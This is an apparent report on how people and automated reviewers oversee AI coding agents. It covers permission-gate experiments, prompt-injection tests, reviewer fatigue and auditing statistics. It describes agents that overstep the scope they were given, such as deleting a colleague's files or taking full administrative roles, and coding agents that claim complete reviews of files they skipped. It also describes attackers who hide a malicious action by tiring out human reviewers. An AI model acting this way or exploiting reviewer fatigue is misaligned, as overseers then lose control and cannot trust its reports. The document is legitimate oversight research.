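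In an early version, the fast stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a set of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Adding the slower stage reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

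The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It withholds the results because an attacker may have hidden instructions in them.

This design can work well when the request is clear. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The reviewer stopped the action because the role didn't match the request.

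Unclear requests are much harder to judge. Ji, Li and colleagues' *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026) tested an early version of auto mode on 128 server-maintenance requests that deliberately left the limits vague. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of the actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which auto mode's reviewer never checked. Among the actions it did check, the reviewer let through 70% of those that went too far and blocked 32% of the legitimate ones.

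In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with newer versions of three products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). Each reviewer judged only its own agent's actions, so the results aren't a fair ranking of the products.

| | Out-of-scope actions approved | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
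| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Claude Code's reviewer blocked 46% of the bad actions and 37% of the good ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Using a stronger reviewing model did not reduce the number of bad actions it missed for Codex or Qwen Code. It did for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage, which the program treats as a block.

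Yang and colleagues traced most of the errors to rules missing from the requests. In one task, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. The benchmark permits deleting only the user's own files, but the user doesn't mention this limit, and the agent tries to delete a colleague's files. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in the output of earlier commands.

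When the researchers added the missing limit to each request, the reviewers' miss rates on the same actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and wrongful blocks fell to 2% or 3%. The agents improved even more, attempting no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs with the limits stated. The researchers took the limits from the benchmark's answers, so the limits were complete and correct, which a real user's often won't be. Even so, for this kind of error, adding a sentence that stated the limit helped more than using a stronger reviewer.

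Reviewers still missed some violations when the limits were clear. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while its owner appears in the output of an earlier command. In a test that used the same procedure for nine models, the reviewers missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without that output and 4% with it. Withholding results is meant to keep out an attacker's instructions, but it can also leave the reviewer unable to tell whose job it is. Codex's reviewer also approved 16 of the 30 actions it rated as poorly authorized but of only medium risk, mostly on the grounds that they were small or reversible.

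To test auto mode against deliberate attacks, Anthropic hired a company called Trajectory Labs to hide malicious instructions in material that agents would read, such as web pages. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against the newest Claude models without a reviewer, so the result is mostly due to the models' own resistance. Separately, the safety company Apollo Research inserted harmful actions into records of real coding work. The reviewer missed 12% of these at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

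The day after Anthropic's announcement, the programmer Simon Willison agreed on his blog that auto mode is better than constant approval, but he wanted independent confirmation of the attack results. He described a malicious package with an innocent name that a project's instructions tell the agent to run before its tests. A person reading the approval prompt would probably miss the malicious package too. Willison doubted that any version of auto mode could stop this attack, and concluded that agents should not have access to data or tools that could cause harm.

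Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones customers rely on, and says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of these systems. This advice is compatible with the experiment, which measured how people handle one prompt among dozens. An engineer who spends 20 minutes examining a database change is doing a different task, and nobody has compared engineers with the reviewer on it.

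### How many prompts a person can handle

If attention runs out, a company has to decide which prompts to spend it on. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a reviewer who becomes less reliable as prompts accumulate. The share of dangerous actions that the person catches at the ℓ-th prompt is

*r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s·max(0, ℓ − C))*

Here *C* is the person's capacity, *s* is how much reliability falls with each prompt beyond *C*, and *r_min* is the lowest reliability possible. Turan sets *s* to 0.02 and *r_min* to 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the person catches every dangerous action for the first 25 prompts, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th on.

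Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions, using each action's risk score to decide whether a person reviewed it. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the safest policy escalated 64% of the actions and still let through 42% of the dangerous ones. Escalating every action let through 57%. Beyond some point, escalating more actions let more dangerous ones through, because reviewing harmless actions used up attention the person needed later for dangerous ones.

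The same formula shows how good a filter has to be. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions in a day and five of them, spread evenly, are dangerous. A person who reviews all 100 catches 55.6% of the dangerous ones on average, or about 2.8 of the five. If an automated reviewer sends only 25 actions to the person, including four of the dangerous ones, the person catches all four. The company is better off with this filter even though it misses one dangerous action in five.

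All of this comes from a simulation, and the result depends on Turan's assumption that reliability falls with each prompt. The 125 actions were much riskier than normal work, since Turan had labeled two-thirds of them as needing approval or blocking. The model includes no breaks. Its reviewer makes no mistakes when fresh, and even at its least reliable catches 20% of dangerous actions, more than Anthropic's testers caught at the start of their sessions. The testers' fall from 17% to 5% supports the downward slope, but nobody has fitted the curve to data from real people, so no company should use 25 or 64% as a target.

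Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system escalated 88% of harmless actions to a person, hiding the malicious action among 50 harmless ones got it approved 40% of the time. When the system escalated 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. An attacker can therefore exploit a strict policy that escalates nearly everything by tiring out the person who reviews the requests.

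### Checking at intervals

An agent can pause at chosen points and ask whether the work so far is right, instead of asking about individual actions. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise real agents. The participants routinely checked the result and, if it was wrong, went back to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything after that point.

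One model schedules checks to minimize the expected total time. For each possible schedule, it adds the time spent on checks to the expected time spent finding errors and redoing work, based on how likely an error is at each step. Checking more often wastes time when the agent is right but leaves less work to search and redo when it's wrong.

In one experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Participants checked the agents' work either at points a model selected or only at the end. Intermediate checks reduced the average task time from 265 seconds to 229, or by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them. Each check was also quicker because people had to review only the most recent steps.

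Checks along the way cut task time by about 29% when the agent's error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, the checks made the task about 4.5% slower. As with missing information about a goal, correcting a mistake helps most before the agent builds on it.

The study compared these checks only with a single check at the end, so it doesn't show that they work better than prompting the user at every step. It also measured time, not safety. Six of each participant's seven tasks contained an error, which gave people good reason to look closely. In the model, agents got each step right 87.5% to 93% of the time, so only about a third of tasks would have finished without an error. An agent that got 99% of steps right would finish an eight-step task without error 92% of the time and would need fewer checks.

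An error in a shopping cart only takes time to fix, but a wrong email or payment can do far more harm. For emails and payments, Zhou and colleagues suggest studying checks that are mandatory however reliable the agent is.

### Which actions should reach a person

Whether an action goes to a person should depend on four things: whether anyone can undo it, how much harm it could do, whether it can wait, and whether the person knows something the automated reviewer doesn't. For the online shop, the results might look like this.

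| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Possible harm | Can it wait? | What a person may know | Who authorizes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the tax code in a test copy | Yes | Low | Yes | Little | Automated reviewer |
| Release the repaired code | Mostly | High | Yes | A big sale starts at midnight | Engineer |
| Email 3,000 customers about refunds | No | High | Yes | What finance has promised | Manager |
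| Pause a checkout that is charging people twice at 3 a.m. | Yes | High | No | Little | Automated reviewer, which then alerts a person |
| Send a password to an outside site | No | High | Yes | Nothing that would justify it | Nobody: a fixed rule forbids it |

Irreversible actions are the obvious ones to escalate, and they seem rare enough that asking about them wouldn't exhaust anyone. A company can also make them rarer. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, so the user can make one decision at the end instead of answering many prompts. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes.

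Holding changes back works for overwritten and deleted files, which made up 83% of the harm and demonstrated attacks in the collection. The other 17% were leaks, and nobody can take back a password once an attacker has it. People may also accept a long list of held changes without reading it.

How much harm an action could do is partly a matter of opinion. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and they agreed only moderately on the 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45. Real people may agree more or less, but a company shouldn't leave each employee or model to decide what "risky" means. A rule such as "ask before any payment over $500" is easier to apply and to check.

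People can approve an action only if they have time to review it. A mass email can wait until the manager has read it, but nobody can approve each step of the response to an attack that is over in seconds. If the company can reverse an action, and waiting would do more harm than a mistake, the automated reviewer should let the agent act and alert a person afterward. The company also has to decide what happens if nobody answers a request for approval, and for an irreversible action, no answer should count as a refusal.

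The most neglected consideration is what the approver knows. Anthropic's testers had little information beyond the command, and their reviews added almost nothing to the automated reviewer's. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue that human participation is indispensable because only the user knows what they intended, and no model can recover information that isn't in the request. They found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined in April 2026, and take this as evidence that companies had reached the same conclusion.

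Wang and colleagues' argument about missing information is convincing, and Yang and colleagues' results support it, but it doesn't follow that a person has to approve each action. If the limit is always the same, such as "delete only my own files", she can state it once and have the automated reviewer enforce it. The widespread use of approval prompts isn't strong evidence that they work, and Wang and colleagues describe them as badly flawed. A person adds most when the decision depends on something she couldn't have written down beforehand, such as what a customer said on the phone that morning. In a 2026 incident involving the UK AI Security Institute, a human reviewer refused a harmful change that an agent had proposed.

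The prompt has to let the approver use what she knows. The engineer may know that a colleague still needs some old files, but that doesn't help if the prompt shows only file numbers. For the few actions that reach her, the prompt should list the effects, the owners of anything affected, how to undo the action, if possible, and any objection from the automated reviewer. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether the user can reverse an action, and asking for extra confirmation if not. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may have been tired or in a hurry.

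A refusal can be ambiguous. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued a different way. He couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the limits he had set. Someone who refuses to let an agent read a password file may be ruling out only that file, or may not want the agent to use the password at all. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting people choose between refusing one action and ruling out the whole approach.

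## Auditing work after it is done

Somebody has to check the quality of an agent's work once it reports that it has finished, whatever people allowed or refused along the way. Audit covers three jobs that need different records.

| Job | What the auditor wants to know | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Does this piece of work do what the person asked, within her limits? | The request and its limits, the changes, and what the tests did and didn't cover |
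| Sampling | How much accepted work has hidden faults, and of what kind? | A complete list of finished work, including work nobody flagged, and the version of the agent that did it |
| Investigation | Where did this go wrong, and what else did it affect? | Everything the agent read, did and reported, in order, with the approvals and the effects on other systems |

At the online shop, the engineer decides whether to accept the tax repair when the agent tells her it is ready. A colleague samples finished work by picking 50 of last month's repairs and checking each one properly. An investigation begins when a customer complains that her refund went to somebody else's card.

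A company that keeps logs only for failed tasks can't find hidden faults by sampling, because those faults are in tasks that seemed to succeed. If it records the agent's commands but not the files the agent read, an investigator can't tell whether the agent misread an order or the order itself was wrong. The agent's summary isn't enough for any of the three jobs, because it may be false.

### When an audit comes too late

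An audit can't undo a sent email, so irreversible actions that could do serious harm still need authorization before they are taken. Sampling protects even less, because an auditor who checks one task in 20 never sees about 95% of the mistakes. Audits can still show whether the authorization works. If an auditor keeps finding emails that a manager should not have approved, the company needs a better approval process.

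Attempts to fix an error can also do damage. When an agent sends a payment and gets no reply, the payment may still have gone through. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Sah and colleagues tested this kind of situation, simply retrying duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. Before anyone repeats a payment, they should check the payment provider's records as well as the agent's log.

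### Silent defects and confident reviewers

Acceptance seems the easiest of the three jobs, because the reviewer knows what she asked for and has the result in front of her. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do it. They had 36 programmers aged 19 to 35 each use a coding agent to write six short Python functions.

The researchers controlled what the agent produced. Its code was correct on two tasks. On two others, the code had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the automatic checks participants had to run before submitting it. On the remaining two, the code failed those checks, and a comment explained the problem. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

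In one task, the function had to add up a member's charges and refunds, but the defective version ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses with valid ratings (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a company can't rely on reviewers' confidence to decide which accepted work needs a second look.

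Time spent was a better clue. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But fixing a defect itself takes time, so this doesn't prove that reviewers would catch more by taking longer.

Participants went beyond the compulsory checks of the code in 65 of the 71 tasks, but often only by doing something generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its work. They produced evidence of the defect in 35 tasks. In five of these they didn't recognize what it meant, and in four more they recognized the defect but failed to fix it. In the other 34 misses they never produced any evidence of the defect, so the main difficulty was knowing what to test.

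A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came in the next task, but one of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.046). The paper also reports an overall rate of 40% for silent defects after a visible failure, which is 14 of 35, but the two groups add up to 13. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, its rate rises from 9% to 18%. The result is a reason not to rely on a past failure to keep reviewers alert, but it needs to be tested in a larger study.

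More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A company choosing an auditor should therefore prefer someone who could have done the work herself. Such people will be harder to find if years of supervising agents erode that ability.

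Feedback may help too. After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had worked, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted. Some of the improvement could have come from practice.

The 39% detection rate is specific to this study's tasks and conditions. Detection ranged from one in 12 on the hardest task to nine in 12 on the easiest. Four of the six tasks contained a defect, which gave participants more reason for suspicion than ordinary work does. But nothing depended on the code, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

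### How many items to sample

An auditor who samples past work needs to know how many items to review. Suppose a share *p* of the items is faulty, and the reviewer finds the fault in a share *d* of the faulty items she looks at. Each item she picks at random then has a chance of *p·d* of leading her to a fault. If she reviews *n* items, the chance that she finds at least one fault is

*1 − (1 − p·d)ⁿ*

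Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives

*n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p·d) ≈ 3 / (p·d)*

The last column of the table uses the detection rate from the silent-defect study, 28 out of 71.

| Share of items that are faulty | Items to review, if she finds every fault | Items to review, if she finds 39% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 | 380 |
| 1% | 300 | 760 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 7,600 |

Reviewing 7,600 items at ten minutes each would take one person nearly 1,270 hours, or about eight months of work. If the reviewer finds no faults, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than one item in 1,000 is faulty.

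Finding no faults in a small sample is much less reassuring than it looks. If a reviewer who catches 40% of faults checks 200 items and finds none, the fault rate could still be nearly 4%. When she does find faults, the company should allow for the ones she missed. If she finds eight faults in 1,000 items, about 20 were probably faulty.

The detection rate also depends on the kind of fault. Nine of 12 participants in the study fixed the ignored refunds, but only one fixed the hardest defect, which merged back-to-back classes into one booking. At a fault rate of 0.1%, a reviewer would need to check about 4,000 items to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault as visible as the ignored refunds, and about 36,000 to find one as hard to notice as the merged bookings. Both detection rates are very rough because they come from 12 attempts each, but a clean audit is evidently weak evidence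 that the work is free of faults that reviewers seldom notice.

Doubling the detection rate halves the number of items auditors need to review, so a company may spend less by giving them better tests and more time per item than by having them review more items. Once someone finds a mistake, such as an agent ignoring refunds, the company can also search all of the agent's past work for it.

### Random and risk-weighted samples

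Random sampling gives every item the same chance of selection. This makes it the simplest way to estimate how much of the work is faulty, but reviewers spend most of their time on harmless items. Risk-weighted sampling gives a higher chance of selection to items that could do more harm or seem more likely to be faulty.

Suppose agents make 10,000 changes a month. Of these, 1,000 affect payments, and 1% of those are faulty, compared with 0.1% of the other 9,000. The auditor has time for 500 reviews. A random sample would contain about one faulty change, while a sample of 400 payment changes and 100 others would contain about four. If she detects 39% of the faulty changes she reviews, she would find at least one in most months with the second sample, compared with roughly one month in three with the random sample.

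She can still estimate the overall fault rate if she adjusts for how heavily she sampled each group. She reviewed 400 of the 1,000 payment changes, so each fault she found there represents 2.5 faults. Each fault she found among the other changes represents 90, which makes that part of the estimate very uncertain.

If the auditor dropped the 100 other changes, she would find slightly more faults, but nobody would learn whether the company was right about where the risk lies. She should also draw the sample after the agents have finished, so that nobody can take extra care only over the work she will check.

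### How much review a reliability target takes

Companies can also send selected work to a person before using it, and the amount of review they need depends on how well they select. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Scale AI, estimated how much review 16 agent systems would need when answering 750 questions about patients' medical records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent searched the record, gave an answer and stated its confidence. Answers below a confidence threshold went to human review, and the rest went through unchecked.

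If a share *c* of answers goes through unchecked and a share *a* of those is correct, and a share *h* of the reviewed answers ends up correct, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

*R = c·a + (1 − c)·h*

The researchers chose each system's confidence threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. The system qualified if they could be 95% confident that its reliability was at least 76%. They assumed that 90% of reviewed answers would end up correct.

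| System | Correct with no review | Answers sent to review | Estimated reliability with review | Lowest *h* at which it still qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 65.9% | 67.7% | 86.0% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

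GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its stated confidence predicted its mistakes less well. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and meeting the target meant sending every answer to a person. If reviewers had picked Claude Sonnet 5's answers at random, they would have had to read about three-quarters of them, instead of 30%, to reach the same reliability.

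The estimates in the table are well above the 76% target, partly because the researchers built in a safety margin, so reviewing less than 30% or 39% of answers could also work. Higher targets required much more review. At 85%, every system sent more than 90% of its answers to review. Newer models would presumably need less, but 76% would be a low target for most medical work.

The weakest part is the 90%, because no clinician reviewed the answers. With an *h* of 80%, GPT-5.4 would no longer qualify. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures imply that the agent was already right on roughly 46% of the answers it sent to review. A reviewer who corrected 39% of the wrong answers, like the programmers in the silent-defect study, and left the correct ones alone would bring *h* to about 67%, just short of what the system needs. The comparison is loose, because reading code and reading medical records are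 different skills, but it does show that Chatrath and colleagues' results depend on reviewers being considerably better than those programmers.

Wang and colleagues report that Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed agent systems and found that 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate the results. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that using fleets of coding agents to produce more code doesn't give a company more reviewers. The book also warns that nearly all of its evidence on oversight predates agents that work for long periods.

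### Investigating an incident

An investigator starts with a known failure and works back to its cause, which may be far from where the failure became visible. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Someone who read only the end of the log would see the agent waiting but miss the earlier mistake that caused the failure.

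A study of 95 failed runs, mostly of agents working in teams, found that the mistake typically occurred about 18% of the way through a run and became visible after another two-thirds of the run. In 68 of the runs, the log contained evidence of the mistake before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. Restoring the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough to fix 35 runs. In most of the others, the plan or the instructions were wrong, so the agent would have repeated the mistake.

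Claude, an AI model, read and labeled all these runs, and nobody has yet compared its labels with a second, human reading. For 88 of the runs, people had marked the step they considered decisive. Claude placed the origin within one step of it in 59% of cases and before it in 37 of the 88 runs, often because the plan already contained the wrong assumption.

A simple text search, which doesn't depend on Claude's judgment, showed that in 26 of 58 runs in one collection, the model provider's content filter had cut off the agent that coordinated the others. In 25 of these, the software running the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The human labelers still blamed an agent each time, and in 21 cases they blamed a different agent from the one that had been cut off. An investigator therefore needs the error messages from the surrounding software as well as the agents'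 logs. She also needs to know which versions of the model, instructions and permissions were in use, and which approval led to which effect.

AI could save a lot of this reading, but it has been poor at finding the exact cause. Wang and colleagues report that the best method on one collection of runs identified the agent at fault in 53.5% of them, but the decisive step in only 14.2%. On a 2026 collection of 2,518 runs, the best of six frontier models found the first mistake in under a third. These models are useful for suggesting where to look, but a person should confirm the cause before the company makes changes based on it.

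### What AI auditors miss

AI reviewers can read every finished task, which removes the need to sample, but they have trouble with the same kinds of work as people. Kraishan (2026) found that agents flagged an explicit error from a tool in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. Smyth and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents skipped assigned files in 68% of review runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. A company should therefore record which files an AI auditor opened instead of trusting its report.

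A second AI auditor can share the first one's blind spots, just as a second monitor can. The chance that both miss a fault is

*P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)*

Suppose two auditors each miss 10% of faults. Together they will miss 1% if their errors are unrelated, but 5% if the second misses half of what the first missed. The overlapping misses in Anthropic's approval experiment showed that the same applies to pairing an AI reviewer with a person.

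Giving AI reviewers different evidence may matter more than using different models. In Zanolini's 2026 study of AI monitors that approve payments, every attack that reliably fooled the monitors worked through a source of information they shared. A rule that counted independent sources was as safe as the best rule that counted the monitors' votes, and it blocked 0.9% of correct payments instead of 7.4%. To audit the shop's refunds, one AI reviewer might read the agent's log while another starts from the bank statement. A person who neither gave the agent its task nor approved its actions should choose those sources and decide what to do about any faults the reviewers find.

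### Outside assessors

A shop can audit its own refunds, but it must rely on its agent's developer, or on outsiders the developer lets in, to inspect how the developer trains and monitors the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model will miss problems that arise while the company is still training it or using it internally. Apollo Research wants to do this work itself, but the argument is sound because outsiders can't judge a company's monitoring from the finished model alone.

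In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. A month later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The terms differ considerably.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
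|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly like Anthropic's own risk teams | An agreed scope for each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require redactions in categories set beforehand | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Openness about limits | METR may say whether it considers a redaction justified, without revealing what was in it | Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work |

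Anthropic may redact certain information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models subvert the methods meant to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well the company's internal tests capture behavior such as deception. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee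 level" access, and that many AI safety researchers think the program falls far short of that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the program breaks the promise but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to let them in.

Auditors with generous access may still be unable to publish the evidence they see. In November METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from an earlier exercise with four companies, stated that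 no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers of the November report have to trust METR's judgment much more.

That trust depends partly on evaluators' financial independence. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access and free use of their models. It still needs their permission for that access, which could make it reluctant to offend them. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

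Other developers may also give outside auditors access. Anthropic, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, says companies pledged in it to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz considers that plausible. If the pilot does fulfill them, a company can keep the pledge while giving assessors much less access than METR has at Anthropic.

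## How supervisors lose the skills they need, and what preserves them

People who could have done a job themselves seem to be better at checking it, as the silent-defect experiment suggested. But when a company gives the work to agents, people lose the practice that makes them good at it, so its supervisors may gradually get worse at checking the agents' work.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. Under leftover allocation, the operator's job is usually to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

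Because automation handles the routine work, operators get little practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting. After years of mostly watching, an operator who once had this skill may have lost it.

An operator supervising an automated process takes over only when something has gone wrong, so the process probably needs unusual treatment. That work requires someone more skilled and less busy than average, but the operator is out of practice and suddenly has a lot to do.

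Knowledge fades along with manual skill. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Software companies may be in a similar position, since many people supervising coding agents learned to program before agents could do it for them.

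The argument applies only when somebody has to take over. Where shutting a process down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommended doing it automatically, so that nobody has to step in quickly. An online shop can often do the same by restoring yesterday's version of its software. Somebody may still have to find the fault, but not urgently. An aircraft in flight can't simply be shut down, so a person may have to take over immediately.

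### Three kinds of loss

A supervisor can be unready to take over for several reasons, and they need different remedies.

| Loss | At the online shop | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Skill decay: she could once do the task, but has lost the ability through lack of use | An engineer who used to trace a tax error in an hour now needs a day | Practice |
| Failure to learn: she never acquired the skill | A new engineer has only ever asked an agent to trace such errors | Training, before she has to supervise |
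| Loss of awareness: she has the skill but doesn't know the current situation | A skilled engineer doesn't know that the agent moved the tax code this morning | Time and information to catch up |

Bainbridge noted that plant operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't get that time. Practice wouldn't replace it, because an engineer who traces faults in last year's code doesn't learn what changed this morning.

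### Airline pilots

In a study published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still control the aircraft well, but they were significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognizing abnormal situations.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern in pilots who fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a simulator and switched off various parts of the automation.

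The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, although only two of them ever practiced with all the automatic aids off. They did much worse at navigating without the flight computer. Only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged where to abandon the landing by at least two nautical miles, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. Nearly all could still operate the older radio equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and what came next.

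The researchers also disabled the cockpit's failure warnings without telling the pilots, and made three instruments go wrong.

| Faulty instrument | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
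| Airspeed indicators | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning |

Almost every pilot noticed the problem, but many then failed to check the other instruments or kept following the faulty one. A test that measured only whether pilots noticed the problem would have made almost all of them look ready to take over.

Casner and colleagues think that pilots keep their thinking skills if they follow along mentally while the automation flies. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), but easily distracted pilots may make more errors regardless of what they practice. The study had no comparison group that flew without automation, and nobody had tested these pilots when their training was fresh. It therefore shows that they lacked some skills, but not that they had lost them through disuse, though the 1971 result makes that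 a reasonable inference.

An engineer supervising a coding agent has to remember how a system fits together, keep track of what the agent has done and work out why something broke. The job requires hardly any hand-eye skill and relies on the kinds of skill that the pilots had trouble with.

### Doctors looking for polyps

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors performed without AI after four Polish centers introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether it used AI.

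The researchers compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

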